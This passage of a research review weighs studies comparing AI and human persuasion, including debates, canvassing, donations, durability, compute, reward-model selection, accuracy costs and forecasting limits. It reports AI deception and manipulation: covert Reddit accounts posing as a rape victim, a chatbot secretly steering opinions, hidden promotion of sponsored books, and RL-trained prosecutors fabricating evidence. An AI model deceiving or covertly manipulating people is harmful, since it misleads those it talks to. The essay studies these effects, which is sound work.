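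After two four-hour sessions, the debaters argued for the same policies again. They wrote longer messages with more checkable claims, but their persuasive effect rose by only an estimated 1.0 point (confidence interval −0.5 to 2.5), which is compatible with no improvement. AI's lead over the debaters, measured each time against the models in the same experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1. The debaters' own gain accounts for only about half of this fall.

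No group of uncoached debaters returned for a second attempt, so even that small gain could have come from practice instead of coaching. Eight hours is also little coaching for people who had competed for almost nine years on average. The experiment makes it unlikely that a day's study of the AI would close the gap, but it didn't test the effect of a year of regular feedback. The coached debaters matched only an AI that the researchers had limited to human speed and message length.

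A few people could be far more persuasive than the average, so the researchers estimated a separate effect for each of the 275 people in the first two experiments. They counted the coached debaters twice, which gave 318 estimates. The highest, for a coached debater, was 9.9 points, compared with 13.9 points for the AI.

Laypeople had about eight conversations each and debaters about eighteen, so a few stubborn or easily swayed partners can distort a person's average. The statistical model reduces this distortion by pulling each result towards the average for that person's group, which makes it harder for anyone to stand out. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 results were significantly above the AI's, whereas about 16 would be expected by chance if everyone were exactly as good as the AI. So there is no sign of a persuader who beats the AI, but eight conversations are too few to identify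 one reliably.

### Donations to charity

People can say they agree with something without acting on it, so Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations in their fourth experiment. After a conversation, participants could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised £824,297 for the same charity from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. The AI was Claude Opus 4.6, the most persuasive model in the earlier experiments, which was told to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

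Compared with the control group, Claude raised donations by 21.3% of the bonus, or about 21 pence per person, and the canvassers raised them by 6.6%, or about 7 pence. The share of people who gave something was 6.0 percentage points higher with Claude, and those who gave also gave more. Participants rated Claude as the more empathetic and enjoyable partner, with stronger arguments.

The estimated effects, 21.3 points for Claude and 6.6 for the canvassers, suggest that Claude was about three times as effective. This ratio is very uncertain because the interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6, so Claude could have been less than twice as effective or more than ten times as effective. The difference of 14.7 points is much more certain, with an interval from 11.3 to 18.1.

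Linch (2026), in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, objects that the canvassers were competing for fractions of a pound, which may not predict how people decide on real donations. The objection is reasonable, particularly because the researchers supplied the money and canvassers normally ask for much more than a few pence. Someone who is good at persuading strangers to commit to a monthly payment may not be especially good at persuading them to give up 20p. Still, the experiment is evidence against the idea that AI can change survey answers but not behaviour, at least when the behaviour costs very little.

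### How long the effects last

In September 2026 Hackenburg and colleagues recontacted all their participants, and 2,782 people from the three experiments on attitudes rated the policies again, typically ten months after their conversation. Among these people, AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4. AI's effect was still distinguishable from zero (interval 0.4 to 3.3), but the human persuaders' effect was not.

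AI's lead over human persuaders therefore shrank from 5.6 points to 1.5. AI's effect fell to about a seventh of its original size, and that of human persuaders fell to about a twentieth. Both remaining effects are small compared with their margins of error, so they are weak evidence that AI persuasion lasts longer. The researchers also had not published a plan for this follow-up in advance, although they had for the main experiments. It is safer to conclude that most of the effect of a single conversation disappears within a year, whether a human or an AI does the persuading.

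About four and a half months after the charity experiment, participants received another £1 and could again donate some of it. Neither Claude's conversations nor the canvassers' had a detectable effect on this second decision.

Persuasion can fade less than this over shorter periods or on other subjects. In a side experiment by Velez and colleagues, a chatbot that presented social media favourably moved opinions by 0.168 standard deviations, and about 60% of that shift (0.101) remained three weeks later. Linch cites a 2024 study by Costello, Pennycook and Rand in which talking with GPT-4 reduced belief in conspiracy theories by 20%, with no loss of the effect two months later. Neither study included human persuaders, so they can't show whether people's influence would have lasted as long.

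How much of the effect remains after ten months may matter little to a campaign that needs votes next week, but a movement that wants to change what people believe would have to keep talking to them. In the quiz by Liu and colleagues, Claude lost some of its lead within ten questions, which is one reason to doubt that every later conversation would work as well as the first. But Claude was arguing for wrong answers half the time, and an honest persuader might keep people's trust for longer.

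### Chatbots and campaign advertisements

Campaign advertisements are another human standard to compare AI with, because they are how political campaigns reach most people. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) tested seven models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI in two experiments with 19,145 participants, reported in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*. They conclude that the models outperform standard campaign advertisements, but the comparison is narrower than those totals suggest.

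Only the first experiment, in August 2025, assigned people at random to an advertisement. It used four of the seven models and one issue, whether illegal immigrants should be eligible for lower tuition fees at state colleges. Some participants watched a video advertisement of 30 to 60 seconds in which a person argued in favour, and others discussed the issue with a chatbot. The video raised the share of people who supported the policy by 13.5 percentage points, and the chatbots raised it by 20.3 on average. Even the least persuasive of the four, Grok 4, raised it by 18.8.

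The researchers had planned the same contest for an advertisement against raising the minimum wage, but a technical fault left viewers with a blank page. They substituted a result from their own earlier study, adjusted for differences between the two groups of participants. The advertisement's adjusted effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the chatbots. The earlier study had originally reported 9.7 points for the advertisement, so the chatbots still lead without the adjustment, but by less.

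The second experiment, in November 2025, tested three newer models alongside Grok 4 but included no advertisement. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest average effect, at 18.7 points, followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4, at 11.8. These results add evidence about which models persuade best, but they strengthen the case that chatbots beat advertisements only if one assumes that the advertisement would have done no better the second time.

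The two formats also take different amounts of time. In the first experiment, the typical chatbot wrote 614 words over seven turns, several times as much as anyone could say in a one-minute video. A longer video might have done better, and so might a human volunteer in the same chat window. The result therefore compares two campaign tools and doesn't isolate the persuader's skill. That may still be the comparison a campaign manager needs, but only if voters will talk to a chatbot for as long as paid participants do.

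### Persuasion outside paid conversations

Velez and colleagues tested AI persuasion when people were free to talk about other things. They built a general-purpose chatbot and had 3,160 people use it for everyday tasks, first for four weeks to get used to it and then for another eight. During those eight weeks, the chatbot covertly argued against some users' views on basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Another group used an unmodified version and had one openly persuasive chat at the end.

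Eight weeks of quiet persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, compared with 0.36 for the single open conversation, about ten times as much. One reason is that basic income came up at least once for only 60% of the targeted users, even after the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to encourage it.

That cannot be the whole explanation. If the other 40% didn't change, the average effect on those who heard the argument was 0.034 / 0.6, or about 0.06 standard deviations, still only a sixth of the open conversation's effect. The chatbot usually made its case in passing, while the open conversation was devoted to that case. This experiment had no human persuaders, so AI might still be better than people at persuading in passing. But predicting AI's effect on public opinion from a lead in a 14-minute debate requires an estimate of how often such debates take place.

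Linch recounts how researchers in Zurich compared AI with people in an ordinary setting by secretly running GPT-4o accounts on Reddit's ChangeMyView, a forum where users post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. The accounts seem to have changed minds more successfully than 98% of real users. When OpenAI had contractors rate arguments that GPT-4o wrote in the style of the same forum, the model reached only about the 78th percentile.

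The Reddit accounts also lied, with one posing as a rape victim and another as a trauma counsellor. The lies make the result a poor test of honest argument, although Linch considers it a more realistic test of what a malicious operator would do. The human users were not trying to win a contest and may have hesitated to invent a life story.

### Speech, personal contact and other professions

All the contests by Hackenburg and colleagues took place in typed text between strangers, so the canvassers could not use their voices or faces. Earlier field experiments found that canvassers could durably change political attitudes through long personal conversations, but the human persuaders' effects in the typed chats were no longer detectable at follow-up. This difference gives some reason to suspect that typing kept the canvassers from using all their skills, although the studies also differed in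 topics and methods.

AI can also persuade people aloud. Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues (2026), in *The AI's Poker Face*, had 616 people hold spoken conversations about feminism with a language model. Opinions moved towards the side the model argued for, and moved further when it argued for feminism. The experiment included no human speaker for comparison, so it doesn't show whether a person would have done better.

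Speech would not necessarily favour humans. Hackenburg and colleagues cite earlier research in which political messages were only slightly more persuasive on video than in text, and another study in which attentive, non-judgmental listening did not make a video conversation more persuasive. Neither compared human and AI persuaders or tested persuasion in person.

These contests also leave out trusted acquaintances. People often hear political arguments from friends and medical advice from a doctor they have known for years. A stranger typing for 14 minutes can't reproduce that relationship, and messages between friends can be unusually effective. An AI that someone consults every day might also gain their trust, so a fair contest would compare a familiar AI with a familiar person.

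The human experts were debaters and charity canvassers. Experienced salespeople, negotiators and politicians might do better, and their jobs involve tasks the experiments did not require, such as working out who in a company can approve a purchase or keeping a coalition together through a long negotiation. Linch puts current AI between the median person and the median professional at persuasion in this broad sense, largely because its visible effects seem smaller than the laboratory results would suggest. But its effects so far could be small because people rarely use it to persuade, even if it is good at persuasion. A better test would be to have salespeople and an AI each spend a month trying to sell the same product to randomly assigned customers.

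## What makes AI persuasive and how much more compute adds

AI's lead over human persuaders could come from the model's size, its later training, its instructions or its information about the listener. *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025) tested these explanations separately. It has the same lead author as the contests with debaters and canvassers. In three experiments, 76,977 UK adults talked with one of 19 language models about one of 707 political positions, for nine minutes on average. The researchers randomly assigned each person's model, the persuasion strategy it used and whether it had personal data about them.

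### Pretraining compute

Across 17 models, each tenfold increase in pretraining compute was associated with a 1.59-point larger persuasive effect (95% interval 1.07 to 2.13). The largest model used roughly 64,000 times as much compute as the smallest, and the trend did not clearly level off over that range.

Larger models often have better post-training too, which could produce such a trend by itself. To rule this out, the researchers gave a set of open models the same post-training, on 100,000 everyday conversations. These models gained 1.83 points per tenfold increase. Models with their developers' own post-training gained 0.32 points, with an interval from −1.18 to 1.85, which includes both zero and 1.59. Scale may still help commercial models, but differences in post-training were large enough to hide any benefit.

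At 1.59 points per tenfold increase in compute, gaining five more points of persuasion from compute alone would take about 1,400 times as much (10^(5/1.59)). GPT-4o took an estimated 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations to pretrain, so a model five points more persuasive would need about 5 × 10²⁸. If the compute in the largest training runs keeps growing fourfold a year, a 1,400-fold increase would take about five years. Given the uncertainty in the 1.59-point estimate alone, the required increase could range from about 220-fold to 47,000-fold, which would take about four to eight years.

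This is a poor forecast even with the wider range, because it assumes that only compute will change. OpenAI's March 2025 version of GPT-4o was 3.50 points more persuasive than its August 2024 version, although the researchers treat the two as equal in scale. On the fitted line, a gain of that size would require about 160 times the compute. The gain seems to have come from changes to post-training, though OpenAI has not explained what it changed. The newer GPT-4o, at 11.8 points, also beat GPT-4.5 (10.5) and Grok-3 (9.1), which used 5 and 12 times as much compute, according to outside estimates.

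### Choosing among candidate replies

The researchers also post-trained models specifically to persuade. They first fine-tuned two open Llama models on 9,270 conversations that had changed people's minds more than expected, given their initial views and backgrounds. This raised the persuasive effect by only 0.26 points, which could be chance. A reward model worked better:

1. The researchers took 56,283 conversations from their first experiment, along with each participant's attitude before and after.
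2. They cut each conversation into partial ones containing the first exchange, the first two exchanges and so on. A conversation of six exchanges therefore gave six examples.
3. They fine-tuned a copy of GPT-4o to read a partial conversation and predict how persuasive the whole conversation would turn out to be. It also practised predicting the participant's next message, whether they would give the latest reply a thumbs up, and how they would rate the conversation. These extra tasks helped to stop it from memorising the training examples.
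4. In new conversations, the persuading model wrote 12 candidate replies to every message, or 20 in the last experiment. The reward model scored them all, and the participant saw only the one with the highest score.

For example, someone might object that landlords would sell up if the government capped rents. One candidate reply might cite a city where few landlords sold, while another might appeal to fairness. The reward model estimates which reply would leave this person most in favour of the policy by the end of the conversation.

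Unlike reinforcement learning, using a reward model to pick the best of several candidate replies doesn't change the persuading model, so it can't produce a reply the model would never have written. The gain depends on how much the candidates differ and how accurately the reward model ranks them. If their true effects follow a bell curve and the reward model is perfect, the best of 12 will be about 1.6 standard deviations better than the average candidate and the best of 20 about 1.9, so writing more candidates soon adds little.

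Selection raised the Llama models' persuasive effect by 2.32 points, from a baseline of 7.3. The smaller Llama model went from about 6 points to about 9. That made it at least as persuasive as the August 2024 GPT-4o, which used around 50 times as much pretraining compute. Commercial models gained only 0.63 points on average. The researchers suspect that these models' candidate replies were too similar for selection to make much difference. All the candidates also followed the same persuasion strategy, so a reward model that could choose between strategies might have increased persuasion more.

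Dalmiere, Marchand and colleagues (2026), in *Successive Training Stages and Large Language Model Persuasion*, had 835 people read texts from a small Llama model at different stages of training. They first trained the model on conspiracy websites to stop it from refusing to persuade. Fine-tuning it on persuasive arguments then increased the attitude change it produced by almost three-quarters. Training it further to prefer the more persuasive of two arguments had no detectable additional effect.

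Different starting points probably explain why that result seems to contradict the tiny gain from fine-tuning in the levers study. A model just trained on conspiracy websites probably had more to learn about persuasion than one trained on ordinary conversations. The last stage also reused the arguments from the fine-tuning stage, so the model had little new to learn from it. Oddly, texts by GPT-4 moved readers no more than neutral texts did, although a 200-word message by GPT-4o moved people by 6.1 points in the levers study. I would not rule out preference training on this evidence.

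### Instructions and personal data

A developer can also make a model more persuasive without training, by changing its instructions. In the levers study, models told only to be as persuasive as possible had an average effect of 8.34 points. Telling them to concentrate on facts and evidence raised it to 10.60, the largest gain from any strategy tested. Moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which begins by drawing out the listener's views, both did worse than the basic instruction. Human canvassers may use these methods better than the models did.

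Chen and colleagues tried the same information instructions on newer models and found no overall benefit. In their second experiment, the instructions raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's effect from 17.4 to 20.3 points and Grok 4's from 10.4 to 13.7, but cut GPT-5's from 20.4 to 11.0. The GPT-5 result is probably not due to chance, because the instructions had also made GPT-4.1 less persuasive in the first experiment. Without them, GPT-5 often urged people to act, for example by calling their representative, and people's opinions changed more in conversations with more of these appeals. However, a model may make such appeals to people who are already changing their minds.

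Information also seems to matter less when the aim is to get people to act. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI could get people to sign real petitions under their own names. In the second of two experiments, a conversation with AI raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points on average. The information strategy was the best of eight at changing attitudes but the worst at getting signatures, raising the share by 16.2 points. The best at getting signatures was a strategy that let the model combine all the others, which raised the share by 23.7 points. Across the eight strategies, success at changing attitudes did not predict success at getting signatures. One reason may be that the AI changed attitudes mostly among people who didn't already support the petition, whereas the extra signatures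 came mostly from people who did.

Personal data made much less difference than many people had feared. In some conversations in the levers study, the model knew the person's initial opinion and reasons for it, and sometimes also their age, education and politics. This added 0.43 points on average (interval 0.22 to 0.64), and no method of using the data added more than one point. The AI can already adapt to people's objections as they raise them, so knowing those objections in advance may save only a message or two.

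### The number of claims

Most of the successful methods made the AI give more facts. The researchers counted 466,769 fact-checkable claims and compared the number per conversation, or claim density, with the persuasive effect. Across the eight strategies, each additional claim was associated with about 0.30 points more persuasion. With the information strategy, the March 2025 GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation, compared with fewer than 10 without it. Claim density explained 44% of the variation in persuasion between experimental conditions, and 75% among models with their developers' own post-training.

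This is only a correlation, since the researchers assigned strategies at random, not numbers of claims. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues tested this more directly by restricting the length and speed of the AI's replies in their contest with coached debaters. Before coaching, the debaters wrote 54 words per message and took about 95 seconds, while the AI wrote 294 words and began replying in under a second. The researchers added a delay averaging 92 seconds to the restricted AI's replies and adjusted its instructions daily to keep its messages near the debaters' average length.

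The restricted AI made about 12 claims per conversation instead of 37, and its lead over the coached debaters fell from 4.1 points to 0.0 (interval −1.7 to 1.6). The restriction also lowered participants' ratings of how much they had learned and how strong the arguments were by about 12 points out of 100, but their ratings of how much they enjoyed the conversation and felt understood fell only about half as much. Conversations had about as many turns as before, so people weren't simply giving up on a slow partner.

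The restriction changed length, speed and number of claims together, so the claims alone may not have produced the lead. At 0.30 points per claim, the AI should have lost 7.5 points by making 25 fewer claims, but it lost only 4.2. The two studies used different topics and models, but diminishing returns are a likely explanation, since a thirtieth claim probably adds less than a third one. If tripling the number of claims adds about four points, the AI would need more than 100 claims in a conversation to gain another four.

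This account explains the debaters less well. Coaching added about 1.6 claims to their conversations, a 54% increase, which implies a rise from about 3 to 4.6. Yet they tied with an AI that made more than twice as many claims. Perhaps they chose better ones, or persuaded in ways that a count of claims doesn't measure. A statistical comparison at equal numbers of claims put humans 1.4 points ahead of AI, or 0.9 points behind when it excluded the restricted AI. Either difference could be due to chance.

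Work on conspiracy theories suggests that the relevance of facts can matter more than their number. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it, then had an AI argue against it. Telling the AI not to use facts or reasoned arguments made it substantially less persuasive. Halving the length of its replies did not, nor did replacing the conversation with a single message tailored to the person's reasons. In the levers study, however, a 200-word message by GPT-4.5 on a political issue was 3.6 points less persuasive than a conversation. One relevant fact may be enough to weaken a specific false belief, while a policy such as rent control has many costs and benefits to argue over.

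Newer models may make more claims even when given the same instructions. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports 2.01 claims per message from a more recent model given the same persuasion prompt, compared with an average of 0.70 in the levers study. But the two studies differed in other ways, and Chen and colleagues' results for GPT-5 suggest that more facts don't always mean more persuasion.

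### Volume and skill

Delivering more information is arguably a skill. The number of claims in the AI's messages predicted persuasion better than the number of words, so padding does not explain why it won. It had to find facts that supported its case and fitted the conversation, and it did so almost instantly. People already admire this ability in experts. A lawyer who can recall ten relevant cases during a hearing has a fair advantage over one who can recall two.

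The opposite view is that the contest partly measured typing speed. The debaters produced about 34 words a minute, including the time they spent reading and thinking. They may have prepared many good arguments that they had no time to write, and the AI lost its lead once it had to write at their pace. If the rules had let them paste in prepared paragraphs, they might have closed part of the gap without being any more skilful.

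The experiment supports the claim that AI is better than humans at persuading strangers by text, but not the claim that it makes better arguments. If the AI leads mostly because it writes more, its lead should shrink in a spoken debate, where a 294-word reply would take two minutes at an ordinary rate of about 150 words a minute and people would probably interrupt. If the lead doesn't shrink, the AI must have some other advantage.

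### The cost in accuracy

The levers study used a model with web search to rate the accuracy of each claim from 0 to 100. The model's ratings agreed closely with those of professional fact-checkers on a sample of messages. Overall, 81% of claims scored above 50, which the study counted as accurate. But several changes that made models more persuasive also made them less accurate. The table gives both effects in percentage points.

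| Change | Persuasive effect | Share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of the August 2024 version | +3.5 | −12.5 |
| Reward-model selection (Llama models) | +2.3 | −2.2 |
| Information strategy | +2.3 | −10 to −16 in the most persuasive models |
| Fine-tuning on persuasive conversations (Llama models) | +0.3, could be chance | +4.9 |
| Instructions to invent facts (larger Llama model) | −0.7, could be chance | −2.5 |

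More persuasive models aren't always less accurate. Among the models with identical post-training, the larger ones were both more persuasive and more accurate. False claims also don't seem to be what persuades people. Telling a model to invent facts did not make it more persuasive, and conditions with more false claims were no more persuasive once the researchers accounted for the total number of claims.

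The UK AI Security Institute's summary *How do AI models persuade?* suggests that a model trying to give many facts eventually runs out of reliable ones. The wording of the information strategy may have made this worse by asking for information the listener was unlikely to know. Obscure facts are harder to recall correctly than familiar ones.

The researchers also estimated the effect of combining the most persuasive model, training, instructions and use of personal data. They used a statistical model to pick out the conversations likely to be most persuasive, then measured their actual effect, which was 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average condition. The AI made 22.5 claims per conversation in this group, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with an overall average of 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate. False claims therefore rose from about one to seven per conversation, and accurate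 claims from about five to sixteen.

Listeners could barely tell how accurate their conversation partner was. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues asked participants whether their partner had lied or made things up. The correlation between their answers and the actual share of inaccurate claims was 0.05, where 0 would mean no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Participants' feeling of having learned a lot was also as strongly associated with inaccurate claims as with accurate ones. So a developer who rewards a model only for changing people's minds can't rely on listeners to penalise its mistakes.

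In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization*, Wei, Desai and colleagues (2026) used reinforcement learning to train small models as prosecutors in historical trials from London's Old Bailey. The prosecutor had a fixed list of evidence, and its reward depended almost entirely on how much it raised an AI juror's stated probability of convicting. With a sceptical juror that began at 10%, one model raised that probability by 37 percentage points before training and by 86 points after, close to the maximum of 90. Fabricated claims rose from about one per trial to more than six. The trained models also fabricated more when they played a house seller or a nutritionist, roles they had not trained for.

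In these trials, misrepresenting the evidence was one of the tactics most strongly associated with convincing the juror, but so were some honest tactics, such as logical argument, and the reward did not distinguish between them. Some of the fabrication was error rather than deliberate deception, because the models often failed to recognise their own inventions when asked about them, and training made them worse at this. An AI juror may be easier to fool than a person, so the figures don't apply directly to human listeners. Wei and colleagues best balanced persuasion and honesty by combining guidance on acceptable tactics, a few honest examples and a penalty for misleading ones.

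## Proposed limits on persuasion

The listeners in most of these experiments had little or nothing to lose by changing their minds. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, predicted in their April 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* that AI would not be much better than trained people at persuading listeners against their own interests. Other researchers suggest that audience size may limit persuasion, since even an excellent argument changes little if few people stay to hear it.

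### Irreducible error

Narayanan and Kapoor think that few tasks resemble chess, where people's slowness leaves a machine a lot of room to do better. They argue that in many other tasks, such as forecasting and persuasion, most of the remaining error comes from chance, which intelligence cannot remove, and people are already close to the best possible performance. In a follow-up, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they again predict that AI "will not be able to meaningfully outperform trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections or at "persuading people to act against their own self-interest".

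Irreducible error is easiest to see in forecasting. A common measure of accuracy, the Brier score, is the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If the available evidence supports a probability of q and the forecaster says p, the expected score is

q(1 − q) + (p − q)².

Suppose the evidence supports a 70% chance that a government will fall this year. A forecaster who says 60% can expect a score of 0.21 + 0.01 = 0.22. Reading the evidence perfectly would remove only the 0.01. Narayanan and Kapoor believe that well-trained teams have already made this second term small. The first term can still shrink with better data, such as more accurate polls.

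Scott Alexander, of the blog Astral Codex Ten, objects that human abilities evolved on the African savanna, where nothing selected for the best possible forecasts. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that they count training, teamwork and tools as part of human ability, and that these keep improving. The essay *AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that this makes their claim true by definition, because every advance in AI also counts as an advance for people who use AI. That is a fair criticism of their general view, but their prediction mentions only "simple automated tools", so a powerful AI could still prove it wrong.

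The same essay points out that a plateau in human performance may look like a natural limit without being one. People's predictions of protein structures levelled off at about 40% accuracy, and then the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

Something similar may have happened in persuasion. If elite debaters had been close to the limit of what a typed conversation can do, AI could not have beaten them so clearly. But that result doesn't refute the prediction, which is about persuading people to act against their own interests. People lose nothing by saying in a survey that they now favour rent controls. Critics often overlook this condition. *AI is Not Normal Technology* quotes it, but then offers GPT-4's success in political debates as evidence that the prediction is already failing.

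### AI and expert forecasters in 2026

The forecasting half of the prediction is easier to test, because forecasts can eventually be checked against events. Astral Codex Ten treats it as a test case for the whole argument. If AI reaches the level of the best human forecasters and then stops improving, Narayanan and Kapoor may be right about persuasion too.

The website Metaculus runs a regular contest between ten professional forecasters and a team of the ten best AI forecasting programs. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals led by 20.0 points per question in the second quarter of 2025, 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in summer 2026. Chance could easily explain a lead of 0.26. In the individual rankings, professionals took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine a season earlier.

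Bots have done at least as well elsewhere. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters, people with exceptional records of accuracy. A system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median forecast on questions taken from prediction platforms, where people bet on events or forecast them. In the Metaculus Cup, an open tournament, a bot was first on 20 August 2026 and bots held five of the top ten places. De Neufville (2026) reports these standings in *Tetlock Among the Machines* and retracts his view from a year earlier that language models could not compete with the best human forecasters. He works with an AI forecasting company, so he is not a neutral observer. By November, Alexander (2026) had written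 in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that AI equals or beats top humans on traditional forecasting questions.

Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes the ForecastBench result. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions, so it has a stake in the result too, but its objections are specific. The human forecasts date from July 2024, and the institute adjusts them statistically to compare them with newer AI forecasts. The superforecasters also worked largely alone and rarely updated their forecasts, whereas they normally discuss questions in teams and keep revising. An AI can also score well by copying betting-market prices. GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had been shown.

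Dominus (2026) checked whether anyone on ForecastBench had beaten those prices. As of 11 August, no forecaster with enough resolved questions had reliably done so, once Dominus allowed for the number of forecasters tested. The superforecasters' median and Cassi's system came closest. So copying the prices could explain much of the AI systems' success on these questions, but the superforecasters had not shown they could do better than copying either.

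The Metaculus contest avoids the problem of old human forecasts, because the professionals compete again each season. Good Judgment says professionals win that contest "by a large margin", which was true in mid-2025 but not in 2026.

Experts may still have an advantage on questions about bluffing. *AI takes people at their word*, by the forecasting company FutureSearch, describes how Claude Opus 4.6 handled a question about the United States and Venezuela. President Trump had publicly cut off diplomatic contact in October 2025, and the model gave a 10% chance that either government would confirm direct contact by the end of the year. Trump phoned President Maduro on 21 November. Expert reviewers found that one of the model's main strategic errors was treating negotiating positions as firm commitments. FutureSearch picked its examples after the fact, but a forecaster who believes every ultimatum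 will do badly at predicting diplomacy.

As of December 2026, AI has roughly caught up with expert forecasters without meaningfully outperforming them, as Narayanan and Kapoor predicted. But their prediction will hold only if AI stops improving near this level, and the bots closed almost all of the 20-point gap in about a year.

How much better AI systems can get at forecasting depends on how predictable the world is. Scott Alexander's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?*, on Astral Codex Ten, discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets beat simple statistical models by only 3% on sports results and 6% on film revenue. This suggests little room to improve on existing methods. Alexander replies that sports leagues deliberately keep teams evenly matched, so good forecasters should have a larger advantage in world politics. He thinks there is about a 70% chance that AI will become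 much better than top human forecasters.

Even so, he expects the gains in accuracy to be modest. He made three rough estimates of how accurate the best possible forecaster could be, using comparisons with past advances, including that of chess programs over grandmasters. Suppose skilled human forecasters give an event a 50% chance, and it happens. On his estimates, the best possible AI would have given it 54%, 56% or 62% on average. An AI could therefore beat every human forecaster over many questions and still be unsure about most of them.

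### Acting against one's own interest

In their essay, Narayanan and Kapoor set a demanding standard for persuasion. They dismiss an earlier test, in which people could give a £20 bonus to charity, as weak evidence because people often donate voluntarily. The £1 donation experiment, in which Claude beat professional canvassers, fails their standard for the same reason.

Signing a petition in the experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues took a little more effort. People had to go to a separate website, enter their real name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the campaign. A conversation with AI raised the share who did this by 12.8 percentage points in the first experiment and by more in the second. In the first experiment, AI also raised donations to the organisation behind the petition by 8 pence. People could click a button up to 100 times to earn the organisation more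 money, and those who had talked with the persuasive AI clicked 2.3 times more on average.

These are real actions, but they take very little effort, and the effect was concentrated among people who already supported the petition. Getting someone who supports protecting trees to sign a petition for it is closer to reminding them of their own views than to turning them against their interests. The experiments also had no human persuaders, so they can't show whether AI did better than a trained campaigner would have.

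Purchases bring in a commercial motive. In Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, 2,012 regular readers each chose an e-book to receive from a real catalogue. The researchers had secretly marked a random fifth of the books as sponsored. The share of people who chose a sponsored book depended on how they shopped:

| How people shopped | Chose a sponsored book |
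|---|---|
| Search engine that ranked sponsored books near the top | 22.4% |
| Chatbot that listed sponsored books first but described them neutrally | 26.8% |
| Chatbot told to persuade people to choose sponsored books | 61.2% |
| Chatbot told to persuade them without being noticed | 40.7% |

Talking to a chatbot made little difference until the chatbot began to promote particular books. The promotion probably did readers little harm, because the researchers had picked the sponsored books at random, so these were presumably about as good as the rest.

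Afterwards, people could swap their book for $1. Between 30% and 39% kept the book, with no significant difference between the groups. Salvi and colleagues take this as a sign of real conviction, since people who had been talked into a book valued it as much as people who had found their own. It also means the AI had no detectable effect on whether people would give up a dollar to keep the book it recommended. When the researchers revealed which books were sponsored, the share who kept theirs fell by about five percentage points in the groups that had faced a persuasive chatbot.

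The largest sum was in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026). Participants entered a lottery for £97 and decided how much of the prize they would give to the Against Malaria Foundation if they won. Some discussed the decision with ChatGPT-5.5, some discussed it with another person, and some didn't discuss it. People preferred the AI's advice, but neither kind of advice changed how much they chose to give. A model that pushed hard for a larger donation might have had more effect, and most participants could expect to pay nothing because they were unlikely to win.

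The clearest case of people losing out is the quiz in which Claude competed with human persuaders and participants earned money for correct answers. Claude talked participants into wrong answers more often than the human persuaders did, so they earned less, but they thought they were choosing the right answers. If acting against one's interest includes being deceived about what that interest is, as in a scam, AI has outperformed humans at persuading people to do it for small stakes. If the listener has to knowingly accept the loss, the quiz doesn't count. In either case, the quiz doesn't fully test the prediction, because the human persuaders were not trained experts.

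None of these experiments combines trained human persuaders with serious consequences for the listener. Researchers could raise the stakes by using larger sums of money, but they can't ethically try to talk people into decisions that would really harm them. This part of the prediction may therefore stay untested even if it is wrong.

Critics have pointed to real events instead. *AI is Not Normal Technology* mentions the suicides of a fourteen-year-old and a Belgian man after conversations with chatbots, and a man whose Replika chatbot may have encouraged his attempt to kill Queen Elizabeth II. These cases are serious evidence that AI can contribute to extreme acts, but poor evidence that it persuades better than people, who also talk each other into suicide and violence. Nobody knows what would have happened without the chatbots, which may have reinforced intentions that vulnerable users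 already had.

### Scarce attention

Persuasion may also be limited by how much people have already heard about a subject. Coppock, Hill and Vavreck (2020) combined 59 experiments on American campaign advertisements and found that the average advertisement changed people's voting intentions by only about 0.7 percentage points. The effect was small whatever the message and whoever saw it. People who see a presidential candidate's advertisements have already heard a great deal about both candidates, so one more message adds little. The larger effects in AI experiments mostly come from policy issues on which people have weaker opinions.

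A campaign's total effect also depends on how many people it reaches. Suppose a chatbot raises support by 10 percentage points among the people who talk to it, but only 1% of voters do. Support among all voters then rises by 0.1 points. If an advertisement raises support by 0.7 points among its viewers and reaches half of all voters, support among all voters rises by 0.35 points, more than three times as much.

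The petition study fits this calculation. Switching from its worst persuasion strategy to its best would increase the number of extra signatures by about 46%, while doubling the audience would increase it by 100%. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that getting people to engage may be the main bottleneck, and they paid their own participants about £12 an hour to engage.

In their 2025 framework for assessing the political risks of persuasive chatbots, Chen and colleagues calculated that a chatbot could persuade a voter for $48 to $74, including the cost of getting people to talk to it, compared with about $100 for ordinary campaign methods. But they thought that campaigns could expand the ordinary methods much more easily.

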